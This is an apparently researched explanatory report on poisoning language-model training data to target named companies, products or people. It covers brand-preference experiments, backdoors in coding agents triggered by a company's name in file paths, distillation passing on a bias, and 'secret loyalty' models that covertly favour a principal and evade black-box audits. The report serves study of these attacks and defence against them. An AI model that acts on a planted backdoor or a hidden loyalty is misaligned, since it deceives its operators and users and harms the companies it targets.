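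In each row, the larger model trained on roughly nine to eleven times as much clean text, which presumably contained about that many times more genuine mentions of the companies. This made little difference in three of the four rows. Being well known may therefore protect a company less than the simple formula suggests, at least when the planted text answers a narrow question such as which manufacturer is better for cargo airlines. But the larger models may also have learned more from each planted example, and the comparison can't separate that effect from dilution. Most of the shift also disappeared during fine-tuning.

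Famous names can work as triggers when the poison is added after pretraining. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used "James Bond" and other phrases as triggers, and about 100 poisoned examples could be enough. Some phrases worked better than others, but all had a substantial effect. "James Bond" would have appeared many times in the pretraining data, and this did not prevent the attack. However, people who post on the open web normally can't add data at that later stage. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also poisoned fine-tuning data about named targets. Mixing in clean data weakened that attack, provided the defender had enough trusted data.

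A model may favour true statements over false ones even when both are equally common in its training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on problems that each appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. A model with 86 million parameters preferred the right answer 59% of the time, while models with up to 26 million did no better than chance. The wrong answers were random, whereas an attacker would repeat the same false story, which may be harder for a model to discount.

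No published pretraining experiment seems to have held the number of planted documents fixed while varying how often the target's name appears in genuine text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes a related design, in which between 10% and 100% of the statements about a fact are false, but it continues training an existing model on such statements alone. The missing experiment looks feasible. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often thousands of organisations, products and people appear in the training data of Olmo models, and finds that a few names appear very often and many appear rarely. Someone could invent claims about names from both ends of that range, plant the same number of documents for each claim, and test which claims the model learned.

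## Shifting what a model says about a company, product or person

Researchers have repeatedly made language models favour one company over another by planting text in their training data. The effect is easy to produce in pretrained models. It is much less clear how much of it would reach someone using a finished chatbot, partly because researchers in the main experiments measured probabilities instead of reading the models' answers.

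### The iPhone experiment

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) described an early attack on a named product in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. They took a small language model pretrained on Wikipedia text and fine-tuned it on about 50,000 Reddit comments, with planted examples mixed in. They wanted the model to write something negative whenever its input contained "Apple iPhone". To test this, they gave it those two words, had it write 100 continuations and judged each one themselves.

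When the planted examples named the iPhone, it took at least 50 of them before the model began to write negative sentences. In a second version, the planted examples contained no part of the name, so searching the data for "iPhone" would not have found them. With 150 of these examples, nearly 20% of the model's continuations were negative. Building them required a search program that tested candidate texts against similar models, which is much harder than posting complaints on a forum.

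The team found a classifier easier to poison than a language model. Fifty examples that named the target were enough to make a film-review classifier label every negative test sentence about the target as positive. The classifier only has to choose between two labels, whereas a language model has to write a negative sentence.

### Fifty pairs of products

Zhang and colleagues moved the attack to pretraining. For their belief manipulation test, they listed 50 pairs of competing products or companies, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video or Fitbit and Garmin, and randomly chose which one in each pair to promote. They added 50 factual comparisons and always promoted the wrong answer, such as that Yahoo handles more searches a day than Google.

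GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each pair and two answers to each question, one favouring each side. The planted text contained 40 of the questions with their promoted answers. The other ten were for testing, so a model could not pass by repeating memorised answers.

The researchers did not count the answers that the models wrote. They gave each model a test question and calculated how probable it considered two ready-made answers, one for each side. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

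p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The attack succeeded on a question if the model gave the promoted answer a higher probability than the rival answer. Each model's result was the increase in this success rate over a clean model of the same size.

After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the poisoned models still consistently favoured the promoted side, both on products and on facts. The paper gives the sizes of these shifts only in a bar chart whose axis runs to 25 percentage points. The factual results are striking because the web contains plenty of correct text about whether Google is bigger than Yahoo or Everest is higher than Mont Blanc.

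### Boeing, Citroen and Pfizer

Graf and colleagues studied three of these pairs more closely, training separate models to promote Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions and answers by hand, giving different reasons for the preference, such as safety, cost or comfort. They put 40 in the training data and used the other 20 for testing.

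The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and a design similar to Olmo 3's. After pretraining on web text from Dolma 3, they went through supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples. The test again compared the probabilities of two answers, which were identical except that the companies' names were swapped, so differences in length or style could not make one answer more probable.

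Clean models chose the promoted company on 51% to 57% of the questions, so they started close to neutral. The table gives the shift from that baseline in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs. The first number in each cell is the shift after pretraining and the second is what remained after fine-tuning.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
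| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the attack worked on models of every size. At the lowest poison rate, it worked better on large models, which also trained on more planted text in total. At the highest rate, the shift was about 20 points for every model size, so the effect may have reached a ceiling. Even at that rate, the largest model preferred the rival on more than a quarter of the questions.

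Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At a 0.1% poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. After fine-tuning, the largest models chose the promoted company on about 54% of questions at all three poison rates, compared with 56.5% for the smallest model trained without poison.

The remaining shifts of 2 or 3 points are also small enough to be partly noise. Each average covers 60 test questions, so a shift of that size is equivalent to one or two answers changing. At 709 million parameters, the highest poison rate produced a smaller shift than either lower rate, which is hard to explain unless chance played a part.

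All the planted text in that table had labels marking each speaker as the user or the assistant. A developer could easily filter out such labels, which would also look odd in a comment section. Graf and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with question-and-answer labels and with plain prose without labels, both at a 0.1% poison rate.

| Parameters | User and assistant labels | Question and answer labels | Plain prose |
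|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 → 7.4 | 18.2 → 8.1 | 17.7 → 9.0 |
| 150 million | 20.1 → 5.6 | 19.2 → 4.6 | 19.4 → 7.7 |
| 260 million | 19.6 → 4.9 | 19.5 → 4.2 | 19.6 → 2.0 |
| 709 million | 20.7 → 0.9 | 17.9 → 2.8 | 17.4 → 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 → 2.6 | 19.3 → 2.2 | 18.2 → −0.3 |

Before fine-tuning, poison written as plain prose worked as well as the labelled text, though the team tested each pretrained model with questions in the same format as its own poison. After fine-tuning, the plain-prose poison had no remaining effect on the two largest models. This matters because people normally post plain prose rather than labelled text. Even the plain prose resembled a chat more than most web pages do, since every item was a question followed by its answer. The team didn't test ordinary reviews or news articles.

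### Why the two studies are hard to reconcile

Zhang and colleagues concluded that planted preferences survive post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, the effect had almost disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters, and the trend suggests that it would be even weaker in larger models.

The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues planted 100 million tokens but divided them among many comparisons, so each pair got about 1 million if all 100 pairs shared one model's poison equally. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, a single pair got roughly 520,000 tokens at the lowest poison rate and 52 million at the highest, and the surviving shift was about the same at both rates. Model size can't be the whole explanation either, because the two studies overlap between about 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

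Several other things differed:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 50 product pairs and 50 factual pairs | 3 product pairs |
| Test questions per pair | 10 | 20 |
| Pretraining text | 100 billion tokens at every size | about 40 tokens per parameter |
| Format of planted text | chats in the formats of five existing chatbots | simple labels or plain prose |
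| Post-training | supervised fine-tuning, then preference training | supervised fine-tuning only |

The cause probably lies in fine-tuning, since that is when Graf and colleagues' models lost the effect. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, and one set may have overwritten more of what the models had learned. The chatbot formats may also have helped the effect survive, because fine-tuning a model to chat could reactivate a preference it learned from text that looks like a chat. The plain-prose result in the larger models fits this idea, but in the two smallest models the effect survived better with plain prose than with labelled text.

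The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, and they made far more comparisons, so they could detect smaller shifts. They did not publish belief scores from before post-training, so their models could have lost most of the effect too. Still, their chart has an axis that runs to 25 points, which suggests that at least some surviving shifts were well above 3. Putting one team's poisoned models through the other's fine-tuning would help settle this, but neither paper reports such a test.

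### From probabilities to answers

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether Marrowby or its rival makes the safer bike. Before poisoning, 5.1% of the model's answers favour Marrowby, 4.9% favour the rival, and the other 90% are that both are fine or that it depends on the rider. Poisoning swaps the first two figures. On the test that both teams used, this is the largest possible change, because the rival goes from losing the question to winning it, even though only one answer in 500 is different.

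A shift of 19 points therefore means that the share of questions on which the promoted company came out ahead rose by 19 percentage points, in a two-way comparison that excluded neutral replies. It doesn't mean that 19% of users would get a biased answer. A real chatbot can decline to choose. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend a product and then pick one, and 17% of the replies were lists, questions or refusals.

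Comparing probabilities can also understate an effect. If the rival was already ahead, the score stays the same even when its lead grows from slight to overwhelming. And some software always picks the most probable next token, so a brand that leads 51% to 49% at the point where a reply must name one would be named every time.

The method is still useful because it takes little compute, can detect small changes, and works on models too small to write a sensible comparison of two airliners. But its results don't always match what models write. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared several ways of reading a model's choice and found that the best one depended on the model. One preference-trained model did best when it wrote its own answer. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how chatbots use what they remember about a user, also found a gap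 between selecting a suitable reply and producing one.

In Parikh's study, the two kinds of measurement mostly agreed about brands. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose probabilities shifted during preference training, while the brands it named changed only in the reinforcement learning stage that followed.

*Layer of Truth* used both measures in an experiment that varied the share of false statements about 52 general-knowledge facts. The models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the statements were false, 27–33% when half were, and more than 55% when nearly all were. Throughout, about a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither the truth nor the planted claim. A two-way probability test would have counted each of those answers as favouring one or the other.

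Zhang and colleagues print a few complete answers. Before post-training, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model recommended HP printers over Epson's for high-volume work and gave plausible reasons. Another answer, generated after post-training, wrongly described Texas as smaller than California and included invented areas for both. These examples show that planted preferences can produce fluent, confident answers, but Zhang and colleagues selected them and don't report how often such answers appeared.

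### Preferences that nobody planted

Models favour some brands over others without any poisoning, and ordinary post-training can change which ones. In late 2026, Parikh asked 102 models about brands in 42 product categories. The models mostly gave Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In 26 of the 42 categories, the brand they gave most often when asked for a recommendation and then a final pick differed from the one they gave most often when asked to name a brand.

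This makes planted preferences harder to predict. Graf and colleagues trained their models on direct comparisons between two companies and tested them on other direct comparisons. A shopper might naturally ask for a recommendation without naming either company, and nobody knows whether the bias would carry over to that kind of request.

Parikh also tracked brand preferences through three open training pipelines. Supervised fine-tuning left them mostly unchanged, but preference training moved them by 11 to 24 percentage points towards the brands that the 102 models tended to pick. The preference data rarely mentioned brands. Among the 260,000 pairs of answers used for Olmo 3, Parikh's search found only three in which the better answer named one of those brands first. Parikh suspects that the changes come from the AI models that judge which answers are better, though the evidence is partial.

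A planted preference would also have to survive that stage, which Graf and colleagues' models never went through. Their models lost most of the planted bias during supervised fine-tuning, which barely changed the ordinary preferences in Parikh's study. A preference learned from many kinds of web text may withstand fine-tuning better than one learned from 40 short passages repeated thousands of times. This is only a guess, because Parikh's models were also much larger and were fine-tuned differently.

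Small firms start at a disadvantage. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose among ten products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions, one with a real brand name and nine with invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that AI search ranked the same page lower under an invented brand name than under its real one.

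A well-known rival of Marrowby might therefore not need to poison any data to keep the workshop out of a chatbot's recommendations. An unknown firm trying to promote itself through poisoning would start at a large disadvantage. The three pairs in Graf and colleagues' study were closely matched, which probably made it easier to shift the models' preferences in either direction.

Giving a model access to web search won't necessarily correct such biases, because the model may not use it. In a spot check, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 web search and asked it to recommend and pick a brand in all 42 categories. It answered every time without searching.

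### Attacks on later stages of training

The strongest effects on what models write come from experiments that add poison after pretraining. Hu and colleagues note that ordinary web users can't reach these later stages of training. People who could add poison then include a developer's staff and contractors, data suppliers, and anyone who publishes a dataset that others download for fine-tuning.

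In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a finished chatbot, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, to find out how deeply a model can absorb them. For each false fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated it as true. The team then trained the chatbot on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One of the false facts was that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.

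The models used most of the false facts in open-ended answers and in practical tasks. A model that had learned the wrong oven temperature for cakes used it when asked to write a recipe page. The models also defended the claims in arguments with a second chatbot. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable, so a plausible claim about a bicycle's brakes would probably be easier to implant than an absurd one.

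By contrast, Graf and colleagues' plain prose had no detectable effect on their larger models. Variety may partly explain the difference, because Slocum and colleagues found that diverse documents worked much better than paraphrases of a single text. But Slocum and colleagues also had two advantages that someone posting on the web does not: their documents made up half of the training data, and no training on clean data followed.

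A planted bias can also pass from one model to another. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) poisoned a 9-billion-parameter teacher to advertise an invented shopping brand, Gibble, whenever it summarised a product review. They added 25 poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set of 10,000. The teacher promoted Gibble in 69.4% of its summaries. A 2-billion-parameter student that learned from the teacher promoted it in 76.9%, although nobody had tampered with the student's training. Neither model mentioned Gibble in other tasks, and their scores on standard tests barely changed.

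The authors say that distillation amplified the bias, but the two rates have error margins of about 10 and 7 points over three runs, so they could be the same. A broader version of the attack, with 50 poisoned examples spread across several tasks, gives better evidence of amplification. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised Gibble in 5.6% of its answers and the student in 33.4%.

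Advertising an invented brand is easier than changing what a model says about an established company, because the invented brand has no competing text. A web author would still have to get a bias into the teacher model. If it survived there, every student model would be at risk of inheriting it, but the study didn't test a teacher poisoned during pretraining.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to find out what makes this kind of attack work. They added 10 poisoned examples to about 1,000 clean ones to make the models include a chosen word (a year, animal, place or person's name) in their creative writing. In the main test, which asked for poems, 11 of the 12 models included the word more than 70% of the time under the conditions that suited the attack best. The average over all conditions was 38.8%.

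The design of the poisoned examples mattered far more than the size of the model. Mentioning the planted word five times in each example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. Longer texts were harder to poison. When each example mentioned a person's name once, that name appeared in 31.4% of texts of about 100 words but only 2.4% of texts of about 1,000.

Words that were common on the web were somewhat easier to plant. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the idea that fame protects a name, because these models only had to mention the word. They didn't have to make a false claim about it that genuine text could contradict. Some other studies did plant opinions about named targets, including *Phantom Transfer* and *ToxScreen* (2026), which made models negative about Elon Musk.

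The training method made the largest difference. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Sun and colleagues adjusted all of the model's weights on the same kind of data, the rate was 4.7%. Companies that customise an open model often choose LoRA because it is cheap. If they train on a dataset downloaded from a stranger, those few hundred or thousand examples may put them at greater risk than anything a rival has posted on the web.

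## Making an agent misbehave when an organisation's name appears

A false answer about a company does harm only if somebody believes it, but an agent that runs commands can do harm directly. A coding agent usually has many of the same permissions as the person using it, so one bad command could let an attacker read private files, install software, delete data or send information elsewhere.

Many agents ask for permission before they act, but this offers limited protection. Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, reports that users accept 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that people would approve a malicious one. But someone who has already approved many commands is unlikely to read the next one closely, and users can also switch the prompts off.

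An agent can encounter a company's name in the files and folders it works with, as well as in the user's request. Suppose Marrowby's owner asks an agent to fix the program that tracks orders. The program sits in a folder called "marrowby", and the name also appears in the settings, the copyright notice and the internal documents that the agent opens. Any of these could trigger a backdoor planted for that name, with no further action by the attacker.

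But people outside Marrowby could also trigger the backdoor, such as a supplier with a folder of Marrowby invoices. If the target were a software company, any customer whose computer has a folder named after the company could trigger it too.

### Poisoned code completion

Researchers aimed attacks at particular organisations' code before today's agents existed. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned autocompleters, which suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. Autocompleters learn from public code collections that anyone can contribute to. The team made them suggest insecure options, such as an outdated encryption setting, in files from a chosen project. Files from one company, project or developer often share text near the top, such as a copyright line, and an autocompleter can learn to recognise it.

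The team trained autocompleters on 2,800 popular code projects plus the planted files. In one based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the insecure option became the first suggestion in 38% to 50% of tests on the targeted files, up from 3% or less, and in 22% to 25% of tests on other people's files. Results for a second autocompleter varied more. The attack on one setting succeeded in 97% of tests on targeted files and 12% of tests on other files, while the attack on another never put the insecure option first.

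The paper also reports case studies in which the insecure option came first every time in the targeted project and never in other files. Schuster and colleagues got these results by retraining the finished model directly, which someone who only publishes code can't do. Data poisoning could favour a target, but in the GPT-2 version about half of the effect also reached everyone else.

A programmer also had to accept the bad suggestion before it could do harm. An agent that runs its own commands may remove that step.

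### Agents trained on a poisoned corpus

Hu and colleagues tested whether poison in pretraining data could affect such an agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, of which 0.1% were poison. Pretraining the largest model took four and a half days on 16 GPUs.

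Post-training used only clean data. The team fine-tuned each model on command-line tasks and general conversations, gave it preference training for safety, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing command-line tasks correctly.

The trigger was any file path (the address of a file on a computer) containing the word "anthropic". Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and all the paths were invented. The planted behaviour was a single fixed command.

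To test the agents, the team wrote 995 requests to set something up on a computer, each mentioning such a path. None of these paths appeared in the planted documents. The agents answered each request 32 times, with some randomness in the answers. The team searched the answers for the planted command and counted an attack as successful if the agent had written it, whether or not a computer ran it. Another language model checked a sample of the successes and judged that 98.5% of the commands would have worked.

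The main results use Pass@32, the share of requests on which at least one of the 32 attempts produced the command. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that produced it. The table gives both after the last stage of training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Parameters | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
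| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

Pass@32 makes rare behaviour look common. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of producing the command, then:

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³²

For the smallest model's 0.7%, this gives about 20%. The measured figure was lower, partly because the three runs differed and partly because some requests produced the command repeatedly and others never did.

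Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but people seldom make the same request 32 times. Pass@1 is easier to apply to a real company. With the smallest model, 200 such requests from staff would set off the backdoor once or twice on average. With the largest model, a single request would set it off about half the time, so the choice of measure hardly affects the conclusion for that model.

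Clean post-training made the planted behaviour more likely to appear. Straight after pretraining, the largest model's Pass@32 averaged 30.2% across three runs, which ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 92.0%, and the later stages barely changed it. A pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, so it may have learned the planted behaviour without being able to show it.

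By contrast, fine-tuning weakened the preferences between companies that Graf and colleagues planted. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training taught their agents to use tools without correcting what they had learned about the trigger. But ordinary fine-tuning data presumably doesn't correct a preference for Boeing over Airbus either, and that preference faded. The two studies differ in too many other ways to identify the cause of the difference.

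The wording of the planted text also mattered a great deal. Of the two approaches the team tried, one reached 92.7% at 4 billion parameters and the other reached 3.2%.

### Did the company's name cause it?

The team trained one clean model of each size in the same way. None produced the command, even when requests contained the trigger, so the poison caused the behaviour. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it in a separate test of 300 ordinary command-line tasks.

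Standard ability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five common benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On the 300 command-line tasks, the finished poisoned agents gave exactly the expected command 11.5% of the time, and the clean agent did so 11.9% of the time. This scoring is strict, because different commands can do the same job, but the agents were still much weaker than those companies use.

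The backdoor also worked on new paths. After fine-tuning, the largest model's Pass@32 was 92.0% on paths it had never seen and 92.2% on paths from the planted documents, so it had learned something more general than a list of paths.

It is less clear that the model had learned to react to one company. Hu and colleagues don't report what happened when the same set-up requests named a different company, or none. The 300 ordinary tasks don't settle this, because an unfamiliar command fits a set-up request better than it fits a request to, say, count files. If replacing "anthropic" with "marrowby" had produced the command just as often, the backdoor would have endangered everyone who asked for help setting up a computer, and it would have been much easier to notice. This is a real possibility, because the attack by Schuster and colleagues also affected projects it didn't target. The missing test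 would be easy to run on the existing models.

The same difference in requests complicates the comparison with secret triggers. The team also trained models with a rare string of characters as the trigger, and the largest reached a Pass@32 of only 10.5%. They conclude that ordinary text such as a file path makes the more dangerous trigger. However, they tested the rare string on unrelated tasks and deliberately left out requests to download or install things, so the gap between 10.5% and 92.7% reflects the task as well as the trigger.

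It is also unclear how far the result applies to names in general. "Anthropic" is a well-known name, but file paths containing it are presumably rare on the web, so the planted documents had little genuine text to compete with. In this respect the trigger was more like a secret string than a company's name in a news story. The team also always put the path in the user's request. They didn't test cases where the agent comes across the name in a document while working, which an attacker might expect to be common.

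### Half a million documents

The 0.1% poison rate in this experiment meant about 500,000 planted documents. The team added them to a corpus that FineWeb's makers had already filtered, so the documents never had to get past a moderator, a crawler or a filter. An attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to plant that many at the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments.

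The number of poisoned documents needed could be even higher for a larger corpus. Every model in the main experiment trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the attack's success depends on the share of poison or the number of poisoned documents. If it depends on the share, 0.1% of Olmo 3's corpus would be about 30 million documents of the same length.

The abstract reports that the largest model reached about 92% at a poison rate of 0.1% and that the attack still had some effect at 0.0005%. The first result used the company's name as the trigger, and the second used the rare string. The appendix reports low-rate runs for both triggers, and the table shows their Pass@32 after all training.

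| Trigger | Parameters | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's name in a path | 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested | 13.1% |
| Company's name in a path | 1.7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested | 51.9% |
| Company's name in a path | 4 billion | 0.0% | not tested | not tested | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
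| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% | 10.5% |

The last column averages three runs, while every other figure comes from a single run. In the low-rate runs, the two smaller models also trained on less text, 15 billion and 40 billion tokens.

The company's name had no effect in any of the low-rate runs. The 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor had no effect here at any model size. The number needed is between 2,500 and 500,000 for the two smaller models, and could be anywhere between 250 and 500,000 for the largest. Nobody has published a test inside these ranges. An attack that needed 5,000 documents would be a far more practical threat than one that needed 400,000.

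The rare-string results do little to narrow the range. With 2,500 documents, the success rate on single attempts was 0.07%, which is still more than chance because the same tasks without the trigger never produced the command. But success was lower with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with 50,000 than with 500,000. Single runs of this experiment are evidently unreliable, and the different amounts of clean text may also have affected the results.

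### Larger models and harder behaviours

The increase with model size is better supported than the low-rate results. With the company's name as the trigger, all three of the largest models had a higher Pass@32 than any of the middle-sized ones. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) also cites a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but leading models go through much more post-training. Many developers also add a stage of training on high-quality text after the main pretraining run. Hu and colleagues left this stage out, and it may or may not weaken the poison.

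A fixed command is simple to learn because the agent only has to reproduce the same few words whenever it sees the trigger. Monitoring software can also look for those words. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a more capable backdoor that makes a coding agent in 2028 add subtle security flaws to software when it recognises an American organisation's code. They suggest a company's name could be part of the trigger. Such an agent would have to invent a different flaw for each program and make it look like an ordinary mistake. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether poisoned pretraining data can plant this kind of behaviour as durably as a fixed command.

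### Secret loyalties

Some researchers worry about models that would choose their own ways of helping an attacker. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. The actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or an executive at an AI developer. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) addresses an extreme case, in which someone uses data poisoning to make advanced AI systems loyal and then seizes power with their help.

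*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper, adds that somebody must have created the loyalty on purpose. It describes how Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions in July 2025. The company said this was unintended. If so, the behaviour doesn't meet the definition, but it shows what a loyalty might look like in a real product.

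The agenda classifies loyalties by how often they become active and how much freedom the model has to choose its actions. A model might act only when given a password or look for opportunities in every conversation, and it might take one fixed action or use its own judgement. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted is rarely active and gives the model little freedom.

In their experiment, the named company was the victim. An agent with a secret loyalty would instead favour the named company, and could harm any of its competitors. Suppose bicycle shops used a purchasing agent that was secretly loyal to Marrowby's rival. It might describe Marrowby's brakes a little less favourably, lose an order or advise a shop to wait for the rival's next model. Nobody would need to plan these actions in advance. A tester who asked the agent about Marrowby might see nothing wrong, because the agent could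 behave well whenever misbehaving would do little to help the rival.

A secret loyalty would require more ability from a model than a backdoor does. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that the model would have to know who its principal is and what they want, notice a chance to help, and judge whether acting was worth the risk of discovery. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that current models lacked the ability to scheme this way for an attacker, but might gain it in the near future. They consider secret loyalties a more sophisticated threat than backdoors, and political bias the least worrying of the three because ordinary tests can find it fairly easily.

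Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned existing models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. The models were supposed to encourage users who expressed extreme views that would help this politician to act on them, and otherwise to behave normally. Models of every size did this in about 70% of test conversations.

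They also put other politicians in the conversations, a kind of control missing from the agent study. The models encouraged the user in at most 1% of these conversations. A version trained without counterexamples did so in 19%, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one, although the automated judge probably overcounted. A model can evidently learn to favour a type of person when the attacker intended only one person, and the same could happen with companies.

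The loyalty took far more data than a simple backdoor. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000, although many of those taught the model when not to act. In a separate test, Lamerton and Roger kept the number of poisoned examples about the same and added more clean conversations. As with simple backdoors, diluting the poison made little difference over the range they tested. The loyalty was active in 61.5% of test conversations when the poison made up 12.5% of the data and in 55.5% when it made up about 3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

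All of this happened in fine-tuning, as did the attack in *Phantom Transfer*. That paper gives secret loyalties as its motive, but its attack only gave the model a positive attitude towards a target, with no plan to help it. No published experiment appears to have created a secret loyalty through pretraining text alone. If loyalties need as much extra data in pretraining as they did in fine-tuning, planting one through the open web would be considerably harder than planting a fixed command.

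## What has been seen outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed model's training data to target a named company, product or person. People have manipulated chatbots' answers about named targets many times, but in the best-documented cases the chatbots retrieved the planted text while answering. In a few other cases, text in the training data probably did shape the answers, but the people who wrote it don't seem to have been trying to influence a model.

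The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. False answers appear in private conversations, so, as Lawfare notes, there is "no post to flag". Anyone who noticed a suspicious answer would have to show that the planted text was in the training data and that the model would have answered differently without it. For a commercial model, only the developer can do that, and developers have little reason to publicise what they find. A failed attack would leave no trace in the model's answers.

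### Telling retrieval from training

Suppose a chatbot starts telling shoppers that Marrowby's brakes fail on hills. The quickest way to check whether the claim comes from a web search is to ask again with search switched off. This works best through the developer's API, where the tester controls which tools the model has. An ordinary chatbot account may also draw on details saved from earlier conversations.

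A single answer is weak evidence of poisoning, because answers vary and models make things up. A careful tester would ask the same neutral question a hundred times each about Marrowby, a similar workshop and a workshop that doesn't exist. If the model blames the brakes in 12, 10 and 11 of the answers respectively, it is probably guessing. Help Net Security's *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages* reports how often chatbots made such errors in one test. The security firm Netcraft asked chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for the login pages of 50 brands, and 34% of the domains in the answers did not belong to the brand. Most of those domains were unregistered or had no active content, so the models had probably invented them.

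A model can't have learned a story in training from a page that first appeared after its training data ended, and most developers publish an approximate cut-off date. An older story could have come from training or search. Comparing successive versions of the model with search switched off can help show which. If the story is missing from the version trained before it appeared but present in the next one, training is the likelier source. Cut-offs are seldom sharp, though, because developers may add newer text during post-training.

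If a developer publishes its training data, investigators can search it for a suspect claim. For Olmo models, the Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the claim there, but the model may have learned it from a paraphrase elsewhere, or guessed. For commercial models, investigators can search Common Crawl, but they can't tell which pages the developer kept. They can also give the model the start of a distinctive sentence and see whether it produces the rest. If it does, the sentence was probably in the training data, and probably more than once.

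The most convincing test is to train the model again without the suspect text and compare the answers. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers usually use a smaller model or a short extra round of training instead.

### Planted text that chatbots looked up

The campaign known to have targeted the most companies is a fraud called Dark Sourcery, which planted false support contacts for HP and other brands. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), three Israeli security researchers found active attacks on 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel sites and banks. Thousands of new posts appeared every day on social networks and on university and government websites. People who asked a chatbot how to cancel a flight could get the number of a fake call centre, which offered help for far more than the official price.

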